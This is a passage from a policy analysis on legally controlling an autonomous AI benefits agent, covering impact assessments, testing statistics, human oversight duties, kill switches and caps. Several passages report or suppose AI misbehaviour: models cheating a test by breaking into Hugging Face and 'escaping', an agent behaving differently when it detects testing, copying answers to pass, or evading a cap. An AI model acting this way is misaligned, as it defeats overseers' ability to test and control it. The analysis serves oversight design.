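
Under HUDERIA, assessors rate each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. HUDERIA suggests that they consider both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many, which would cover the 40 suspended households as well as 14,000 households that each lose €2. It ranks avoiding harm above reducing it, and both above restoring or compensating the victims. But HUDERIA is not binding, and project teams may use only the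 parts they want, so a legislature that wants the zero questions answered would have to make them compulsory.

### What to do with an unknown answer

When staff filling in the Canadian questionnaire do not know the answer to a question, the Government of Canada instructs them to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but it is the opposite of cautious for questions about risk, because an unknown risk gets the lowest score.

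If the agent would score 95 points with full information, but staff can't answer the questions that account for 11 of them, the score falls to 84. That is just under 50%, so the agent moves down to Level II and may suspend payments by itself. The agent gets more freedom because the department knows less about it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and some gaps are to be expected the first time. But a law could require the highest score for any risk question that staff still can't answer before launch.

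The European methods have a milder form of the same weakness. Article 9 covers "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, so a company that has not looked for a fault may argue that it could not have foreseen the fault. HUDERIA generally bases the probability of a harm on information indicating that the harm is likely to occur, so an assessor could treat a harm nobody has studied as improbable.

A precautionary assessment would report gaps in knowledge as findings. The city would list, for example, that no test included payslips from the region's largest employer and that nobody has read the letters the agent sends to employers. For each gap, the city would state who will investigate it and what the agent may not do until the investigation is finished. The agent could work on other claims while the company obtained the payslips.

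Doubt also has to count against release. A simple way to do this is to compare the legal limit with the highest error rate that the test results make plausible, not with the best estimate. Suppose the law allows at most 5% of suspensions to be wrong, and the company tests the agent on old cases:

| Suspensions tested | Wrong | Best estimate | 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 4% | about 7% | Fail |
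| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | just over 5% | Fail |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4% | about 4.8% | Pass |

The best estimate is the same in all three tests, so a law that relied on it would let the company stop after 200 cases. A law that relied on the upper limit would make the company pay for more evidence. This would give it the incentive Arcuri wanted, because a lack of evidence would delay its own product.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and asks Canada to make safety cases mandatory. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AIGS Canada, which campaigns for AI safety, wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. Unlike a questionnaire, which can be complete even if its answers are alarming, a safety case fails if its argument has a gap. Assessing one also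 takes much more skill, and few city governments employ people who have it.

### What an error-free test proves

Article 9 requires a system to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market. Defining these in advance prevents the provider from choosing criteria after it has seen the results. The Act does not supply the numbers, so they have to come from the provider or a technical standard.

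A very strict standard can require a lot of testing. Suppose the law required evidence that fewer than 0.1% of suspensions are wrong. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small error rates, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The company would therefore need to check about 3,000 suspensions and find no errors.

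| Suspensions checked, none wrong | Upper limit on the error rate | Time needed at full launch | Time needed in a one-tenth pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 working days | 1 month |
| 300 | 1% | 6 working days | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 month | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 months | 30 months |

The 95% means that if the true error rate were 0.1% or more, a clean run of 3,000 would happen at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

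The last column is a problem for the capped pilot, which would produce only 1,200 suspensions in a year, enough to support a limit of 0.25% at best. The company can make up the shortfall with old cases, which put nobody's income at risk, but someone still has to establish the right answer in each one. At 15 minutes a case and €40 an hour, reviewing 3,000 cases would cost €30,000, which is small compared with the €1 million a year the agent is supposed to save.

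The benefit agent would fail this test every time, since at a 4% error rate it makes about 120 errors in 3,000 suspensions. The city could fairly reply that its officers would fail too. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. A law that requires a test with no errors will reject many systems that meet its own standard, so it should let a company continue testing after an error if a larger sample can still show that the error rate is within the limit. With one error, the company needs a total of about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

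These calculations assume that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 3,000 cases supports a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

### When the limit stops holding

The formula requires independent cases, but software tends to make the same mistake on similar cases. Suppose the 3,000 suspensions involve people from only 100 employers, and the agent's errors depend on how each employer lays out its payslips. If the agent reads one payslip from an employer correctly, it will read the others correctly too, so the others add almost no information. The company then has closer to 100 independent cases, and the upper limit is 3%. A regulator should ask how many different kinds of case the test covered, as well as how many cases.

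The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, including the time of year. If the company replaces the underlying AI model, strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. Requiring 3,000 new cases after every small update would be excessive, but the AI Act's trigger for a new assessment may be too narrow. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A company could describe its future updates very broadly in that assessment and later claim to have planned them all. The law should treat a change as planned only if the company also tested it.

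AI agents pose a further problem because they choose their own actions. Three thousand correct suspensions provide no evidence about the agent's letters to employers, or about a task that an officer invents next month, such as finding claimants who may have moved abroad. The company can test the tasks it has thought of, but the city gave the agent powers that allow many others. Removing the powers the agent doesn't need is often easier than testing what it might do with them.

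An agent can also cheat on its developer's test, as the OpenAI models did in July 2026 by breaking into Hugging Face. A developer that looked only at the final scores might have mistaken the cheating for skill. The benefit agent could get a perfect score by copying the officers' answers from an old file and still be useless on new claims, so testers should read the record of what it did in each case.

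A system may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less until it was over, which regulators exposed in 2015. An AI agent might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, for example if it can tell invented claimants from real ones. In that case, even a million successful tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use, because it would treat real claimants differently.

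One remedy is to run the agent on live claims for a while as officers continue to make the actual decisions. The agent then handles the same kind of files in the test as it will later. But it cannot send real letters or react to the replies, so this works for single decisions but much less well for a long series of actions. The Council of Europe counts a gradual launch to a limited group as a safeguard in itself, and for agents such a launch is probably also the most informative test.

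### How well assessments have worked

Governments that require assessments have had trouble getting departments to produce them. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that soon after Canada introduced its questionnaire, departments had submitted only one completed assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Some years later, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published assessments.

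In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 AI systems. The two figures suggest that outsiders can examine an assessment for only a small share of the AI systems the government runs. They do not yield a compliance rate, because they come from different years and many of the 409 systems play no part in decisions about members of the public.

The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and they had published only 5% of the systems in the national algorithm register. Some of these gaps are excusable because 167 of the systems were still experimental. The auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems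 as low risk. Nearly a year later, the Dutch cabinet accepted that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

Completed forms can also be uninformative. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in the Canadian register and found that the entries described the technology but systematically obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run it. The paper warns that such documents can turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". It studied the register and not the impact assessments, so it is only indirect evidence about the assessments, but the same departments write both under similar pressures. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, adds that people can misread a score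 as a measurement. Canadian officials set the points for each question by comparing its importance with that of the others, so the total partly reflects their opinions.

Defenders reply that the practice is new and improving. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, people who work with the Canadian assessments say that IT departments often wrote the early ones alone. They say quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined, especially at the immigration department, which accounts for nearly half of the published assessments. The Government of Canada likewise describes its register as an early version for gathering comments. These are mostly the views of people involved, but the explanation is plausible, since a programmer might not think to ask what happens to a refugee who cannot read a decision letter.

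All this evidence comes from counting or reading documents. It would be more useful for a legislature to know whether departments that assessed their systems went on to make fewer wrong decisions. To find out, it would have to require them to publish error rates from before and after the launch. An assessment can still be useful without such proof. If the city publishes a prediction of 10 wrongful suspensions a month and claimants' lawyers later find 40, they can hold the city to its prediction.

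### Who can refuse

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. *High risk requirements*, a summary for companies, lists biometric systems and some safety components as needing an outside assessor. The company behind the benefit agent would therefore check its own product. **Self-assessment** is quick and cheap, and the company knows the agent best. But the company earns money only if the agent passes, and the city also has an interest in approval because it wants to save €1 million a year.

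An outside auditor has less to gain than an organisation assessing its own system. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The department that awards housing benefits was among those with inadequate IT controls. A manager filling in a form may sincerely believe that access is restricted, but an auditor who examines the access list finds this sort of fault quickly.

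A reviewer's independence is easy to weaken. Canadian departments select their own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the Directive lets them hire a private contractor. A contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to soften criticism. Unless the law provides otherwise, a department can also publish a critical review and launch the system anyway.

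Under **prior approval**, a system cannot be used until an authority approves it. In the Waddenzee case, the Dutch authorities had to refuse cockle fishing if reasonable doubt remained. The UK Parliament's human rights committee has called for prior approval of AI. Canada's highest level is only a partial example, because the government approves its own system.

The main objection to requiring approval before use is the cost. Suppose a country's public bodies propose 500 AI systems a year and each approval takes an expert 20 days. That is 10,000 days of work a year, enough for about 50 full-time experts, whom technology companies also want to hire. The city would also lose savings while it waited for approval. Officials may become too cautious, because the public will blame them if a system they approved fails but will rarely blame them for delaying a good one.

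Requiring approval for only some systems seems the best compromise. If only one in ten needed it, five experts could do the work. Every system above the threshold for significant harm would need a published assessment. Those that can take away someone's income, home or liberty without a person first examining the case would also need an authority's approval. The authority should be independent of both the city and the company. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because an understaffed authority would then let everything through. While it waited, the city could run a capped pilot that met the conditions set out earlier.

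A clause on these lines could read:

> Before full use of an autonomous AI system that poses a risk of significant harm, its provider and deployer shall test it, publish an assessment of the remaining risk and list every material question they cannot answer. If the system can deprive a person of income, home or liberty, the deployer shall not begin full use until an authority independent of both has approved the assessment, and the authority shall treat each unanswered question as a reason to refuse. The provider and deployer shall repeat the assessment before any change to the system, its powers or its conditions of use that the tests did not cover. [Alternative: The provider and deployer shall decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and shall send the assessment to the authority, which may prohibit use within [60] days.]

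## Requiring human intervention and control while the system acts

An assessment can show how often the benefit agent makes the mistakes the company tested for. Other faults may appear only in use, so the law also needs a duty that applies while the agent works. Someone in the city must be able to block a particular suspension and limit or shut down the whole agent.

### Four forms of the duty

The duty can take four forms, which a legislature can combine. They differ most in what happens when nobody does anything.

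| Form | If nobody acts | Fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action does not happen | Serious actions that can wait |
| A waiting period in which a person can object | The action goes ahead when the period ends | Actions that do no harm until a known date |
| Live monitoring with a stop function | The system carries on | Faults that show up at once as something unusual |
| Fixed limits on what the system may do | The system carries on, but only up to the limit | Fast or frequent actions |

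Approval is the safest form of control for claimants, because the payment continues if the officer is off sick. The usual objection is that approving every step removes the benefit of automation, and the city's figures support this. At 15 minutes each, approving all 20,000 monthly decisions would take 5,000 hours a month and cost €2.4 million a year, while the agent saves €1 million a year. But approving only the 1,000 monthly suspensions would cost €120,000 a year. The expense of approving everything is therefore a poor reason to drop approval where a mistake could make a family lose its home.

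A waiting period is cheaper. The agent can write to the claimant as soon as it decides to suspend a payment, and the claimant can object and have an officer examine the case. This costs the city little as long as the period ends before the payment date. If the period ran past that date for all 960 correct suspensions in a month, the city would pay out €672,000 and then have to recover it. The main weakness is that failing to respond counts against the claimant, as it did under MiDAS.

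Live monitoring works for catching a sudden surge in suspensions but poorly for catching a single wrong one, which looks like the others on the list even to an alert officer. Fixed limits do not depend on anyone's attention, but they are crude, since a limit of 60 suspensions a day blocks the 61st even if it is correct.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act largely leaves open what form human oversight takes. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guideline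 on putting them into practice, with examples that include a system that grants aid to families.

Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. AESIA recommends telling the officials who grant aid, in everyday language, how accurate the system has been and how consistently it treats similar families. A benefits officer might see a list of employers whose payslips the agent often misreads, and the day's count of suspensions compared with the usual 50.

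To keep officials alert to automation bias, AESIA suggests training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately proposes something wrong, such as an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income. The official should notice and correct the error. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because in live use a deliberate error could lead to a wrong decision in a real case. A regulator can inspect the test results much more easily than an official's state of mind.

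To help overseers interpret the system's output, AESIA recommends using language suited to the reader and giving counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, an officer who reads "with €200 less income, the payment would have continued" knows to check the income figure.

The overseers must be able to ignore or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case. AESIA goes further than the Act and usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act first and reversing mistakes later, because the effect on people's rights may be hard to undo. In the aid example, an official validates every amount. An agent that suspends payments before an officer has seen the case would not meet this recommendation.

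A "stop" button or similar procedure must halt the system "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state or set a time limit. AESIA adds that deactivation should be immediate and that the deployer should have a plan for keeping the service going.

The system must make all five abilities possible "as appropriate and proportionate", but it is less clear whether the city has to use them. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, points out that no provision expressly obliges deployers to exercise oversight, though they must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. It still concludes that the duty exists, partly because the impact assessment under Article 27 has to describe how the deployer carries out oversight. This is probably right, but a new law could settle the question with one sentence stating the duty.

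The Act requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do particularly serious harm in these areas.

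### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's new employment law, SB 947, is more specific about the human's task. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting in part to its "unfocused notification requirements", according to HR Dive. He signed the narrower SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States.

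The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires a human for decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. It sets three rules:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
- An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The human may use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
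- If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the human concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The employee must also receive a separate written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, with a contact for questions.

To "corroborate" an output, a manager must do more than click "approve", and an output without support cannot count toward the decision. The weak point is the choice of evidence. CDF Labor Law advised employers in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that a manager would need to review evaluations, files, work product and interviews, but the signed text only gives these as examples and allows the employer to use the original data alone. If a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for an hour a day, a manager who compares the system's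 recommendation with the scanner's log will find that they agree. A stricter law would require at least one source that the system did not use, or a chance for the worker to respond before the decision.

The Act does not define "primarily" or say how long the human must spend. But once someone has shown that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the Act.

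The version history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that late amendments changed "worker" to "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the summary of covered decisions. Deactivation is the usual word for closing a driver's account on a delivery or taxi app, so the Act probably excludes many people who work through apps as contractors. The Act covers city governments as employers, so a Californian city that used software to discipline its benefits officers would need a human to corroborate the decision. It does not give benefits claimants the same protection when software stops their payments.

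### Trading systems that are too fast for approval

A manager can read the file before an employee is dismissed, but nobody can approve each order from a firm that trades shares by algorithm, because it may send thousands a second. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard for such firms, instead combines limits, monitoring and an emergency stop.

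Automatic controls must block orders with prices outside a set range, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages before they reach the market. The firm must also have a throttle, which counts how often an algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

During trading, the trader in charge and a separate risk-control function must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Risk-control staff must not be subordinate to the trader, who might be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability the standard calls "kill functionality". To trace problems, it must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader sent each order.

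The kill function cannot undo completed trades, and switching off the benefit agent does not return money it has already withheld or recall a letter to an employer.

The standard also lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A city would need a similar exception in January, when new benefit rates might legitimately cause more suspensions than usual.

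This model still depends on enforcement. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued guidance in February 2026 because national supervisors had differed on several points, including the controls that apply before an order reaches the market (ESMA, 2026).

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. An American rule had required firms like it to have automatic limits since 2011. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American financial regulator, describes what happened at Knight without them.

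In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 it had moved the counter that stopped the function once a customer's order was complete. On the missed server, the switch therefore started Power Peg, which sent orders without end.

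The table combines the SEC's account with two others. The consultant Henrico Dolfing (2019) reconstructed the events, and *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reported how far trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose above the previous week's average.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system starts sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
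| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server begins repeating orders. |
| First minute | Volume is 12% above average. |
| Third minute | Volume is 116% above average. |
| 9:34 | Analysts at the exchange trace the extra volume to Knight. |
| 9:34 to 9:58 | Knight's staff look for the cause while the system goes on trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spreads the fault to those as well. |
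| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average. Dolfing dates the shutdown to this minute. |
| About 10:15 | Volume is nearly back to normal. The SEC's count of about 45 minutes ends here. |

Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Popper (2012) calculated from an early estimate that it lost about $10 million a minute. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

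The exchange detected the problem in about four minutes. Knight then took between 24 and 41 minutes, depending on the source, to decide what to do and stop the system. At $10 million a minute, a shutdown at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $50 million, and probably less, since the volume was still building. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. A law should require the deployer to decide in advance who may stop the system and which signs justify stopping it. It should also require the deployer to stop the system before looking for the cause.

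Even a fast human response would have been expensive. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the system in about a second.

A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. According to Dolfing, the exchange's automatic brakes did not halt the trading because they responded to sharp price changes, not to volume. A cap on how many euros the benefit agent withholds would likewise not limit how many letters it sends accusing people of fraud.

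Dolfing adds that the head of the exchange tried to call Knight's chief executive, who was at home recovering from knee surgery. The EU standard requires firms to keep their monitoring staff reachable at all times and to test the contact procedures. A food bank or a tenants' charity may well be the first to notice that something is wrong with the benefit agent, so these groups need a phone number that someone answers.

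### How many people a fault can reach

The delays at Knight suggest a simple formula for the harm a fault can do before someone stops it:

people affected = decisions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)

The benefit agent makes 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour working day. Suppose a fault makes it suspend every claim it handles. If the city notices after two working days and stops the agent at once, 2,000 households will have had their claims suspended. If managers instead spend four working hours arguing about what to do while it keeps running, another 500 households will be affected.

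According to the formula, detecting the fault sooner would help more than speeding up the stop procedure. An alert that revealed the fault after one hour instead of 16 would spare 1,875 households, while shortening the stop procedure from half an hour to one minute would spare about 60.

A cap on suspensions limits the damage even if nobody is watching. The agent normally suspends 50 payments a day. With a daily cap of 60, the same fault would affect 120 households in two days. If the cap worked like the trading throttle and blocked all further suspensions until a named officer had investigated, the fault would affect only 60. The agent would reach the cap in 29 minutes, so the city would also learn of the fault on the first morning.

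A tight cap causes false alarms. If the number of justified suspensions varies at random around 50, it will exceed 60 on about one normal working day in 15, and officers may begin restarting the agent without looking. A cap of 75 would almost never block a normal day's work and would still limit the two-day total to 150.

A slow fault does not trigger a cap of this kind. If the agent misread one employer's payslips and wrongly suspended eight extra households a day, the daily total would be about 58. Over 240 working days, the fault would affect 1,920 households, almost as many as the sudden fault would affect without a cap. Only a review of past decisions is likely to find it.

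The agent must also be unable to change or avoid the cap. In Principle cites the AI Act's preamble, which calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Such constraints are nearly always appropriate for an AI agent, as the OpenAI models' escape showed. Separate software should count every payment that the agent stops or cuts. If it counted only stopped payments, the agent could avoid the cap by reducing a payment to €1 instead of suspending it.

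### Sorting actions into tiers

The law does not need to choose one form of oversight for the whole agent. It can sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the city could reverse it:

| Tier | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or easy to correct | Asking for a payslip, approving a routine claim | The agent acts alone, within limits |
| Serious, but reversible until a known date | Suspending a payment that is a small part of a household's income | The claimant receives notice, and an officer examines the case if the claimant objects before that date |
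| Serious and hard to reverse | Stopping or refusing a household's main income, accusing someone of fraud, telling an employer about a suspicion | An officer examines and approves the action first |
| Never necessary | Deleting case records, changing its own limits | The agent has no technical means to do it |

Suppose 400 suspensions and 400 refusals a month concern a household's main income. At 15 minutes each, examining them would take 200 hours a month and cost €96,000 a year, less than a tenth of what the agent saves. A legislature could reasonably put every suspension in this tier, since that would also be affordable.

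The effects of a decision can become harder to reverse over time. The city can cancel a suspension before the payment date without any loss to the claimant, but a month later the household may already owe rent.

A series of steps that each seem harmless can also cause serious harm. The agent might change a claimant's address because of a typing error, send a question to the new address and close the claim when nobody answers. The first two steps don't need approval, but they lead to a household losing its income. The law should place a series of actions in the tier of its most serious likely result.

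### Stopping without doing more harm

Switching a system off can itself hurt people. If the benefit agent also released the monthly payments to 14,000 households and the city shut it down on the 29th, all of them would miss their money the next day, whereas the capped fault would affect only 120 households. Managers who know this will take longer to decide whether to shut the system down. A stop function is therefore useful only with a safe fallback, a prepared way of working that protects people while the system is off.

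The trading standard requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". Firms must plan how to manage the remaining orders and positions, and test the arrangements every year.

A sensible fallback for the city would be to continue all payments at the last approved amount and postpone new suspensions. If the agent were off for five working days, this would delay 240 correct suspensions. Even if each of those households received one more payment, the city would pay out at most €168,000, some of which it could recover.

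New claims are harder, because someone has to decide them. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 decisions a day would occupy about 31 officers, and a city that bought the agent to save on wages may no longer employ them. The city would have to keep enough trained staff for the most urgent claims and practise switching to human decisions, since Knight's attempt to go back to its old code only spread the fault.

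No single fallback suits every system. Continuing the last payment is safe in a benefits office, but with an insulin pump, AESIA's other example, either repeating the last dose or giving none could be dangerous. The law can require a safe fallback in general terms and leave the provider and deployer to specify it for each system before launch.

A clause on these lines could read:

> A deployer shall not let an AI system take an action that could cause significant harm and is hard to reverse until a person with the relevant evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse has examined and approved it. For all other actions of an autonomous AI system, the provider and deployer shall set limits that the system cannot change, so that a fault cannot affect more than [number] people before someone stops it. They shall name the persons who may stop the system and a fallback that protects the people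 who depend on it, and shall test both at least once a year. [Alternative: The deployer shall ensure that a competent person monitors the system whenever it is acting and can stop it immediately.]

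## Checking that the human supervisor can catch errors

Requiring an officer to approve each suspension protects claimants only if the officer notices the wrongful ones. Michigan's experience gives reason for doubt, since the agency later reversed 44% of the MiDAS fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. If the city's officers catch 60% of the benefit agent's wrongful suspensions, the number falls from 40 a month to 16. If one in 100 of the uncaught suspensions leads to an eviction, the chance that at least one family loses its home within a year falls only from 99% to about 85%. The 60% is a guess, and most laws on human oversight don't require anyone to check it.

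### What the policies assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green found none that required testing, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it.

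Green argues that most of the evidence suggests human supervisors can't catch a system's errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. London police who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. People also make mistakes when they overrule a machine. American judges often rejected a risk-scoring program's advice to release defendants, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more.

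Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators made a mistake, but the department's leaders had chosen a system that made such mistakes likely. A city could defend a faulty benefit agent by pointing to the officers who oversee it, and then blame those officers when a family lost its income.

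### Professionals with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more money when they chose well.

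About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others received advice from either a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic one the professionals discriminated against women. Yet they did not follow the advice closely, choosing the better-rated applicant only about 55% of the time even when their ratings were two grades apart. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation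 bias.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops, where they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The task was artificial, and finding errors was not the participants' job. But a benefits office trying to save money would probably put similar pressure on its officers to place its interests above fairness.

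### Whether a person improves the result

Whether adding a person to an AI system improves results depends largely on which is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

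Two tasks from one of the underlying papers illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues say the likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

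These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect in either direction, so the loss might have been fading, but newer evidence suggests it persists. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across very different studies, but it gives drafters a useful hint.

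These averages give all errors equal weight, but a benefits law does not have to. Suppose the city's officers catch 24 of the 40 wrongful suspensions but also cancel some of the 960 correct ones. If they cancel more than 24 of the correct ones (2.5%), the office makes more mistakes than the agent would have made alone. A legislature could still prefer this result, since a mistaken payment usually does less harm than a wrongful suspension.

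### Supervising an agent

An AI agent is harder to check than a program that gives a single piece of advice, because it hands over finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work on six tasks with a coding agent, one that writes and changes software. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had explained in the instructions that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

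The participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An officer's assurance that a suspension is sound is therefore poor evidence that it is. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

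*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the largest test, in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked 1,053 paid testers for permission to run commands. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

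Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not risking their own files. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking for approval does not work, but notes that the automatic check still misses 11%.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another, so the 39% is not an error rate. Still, people seem to pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. This supports asking officers to examine suspensions rather than everything the agent does.

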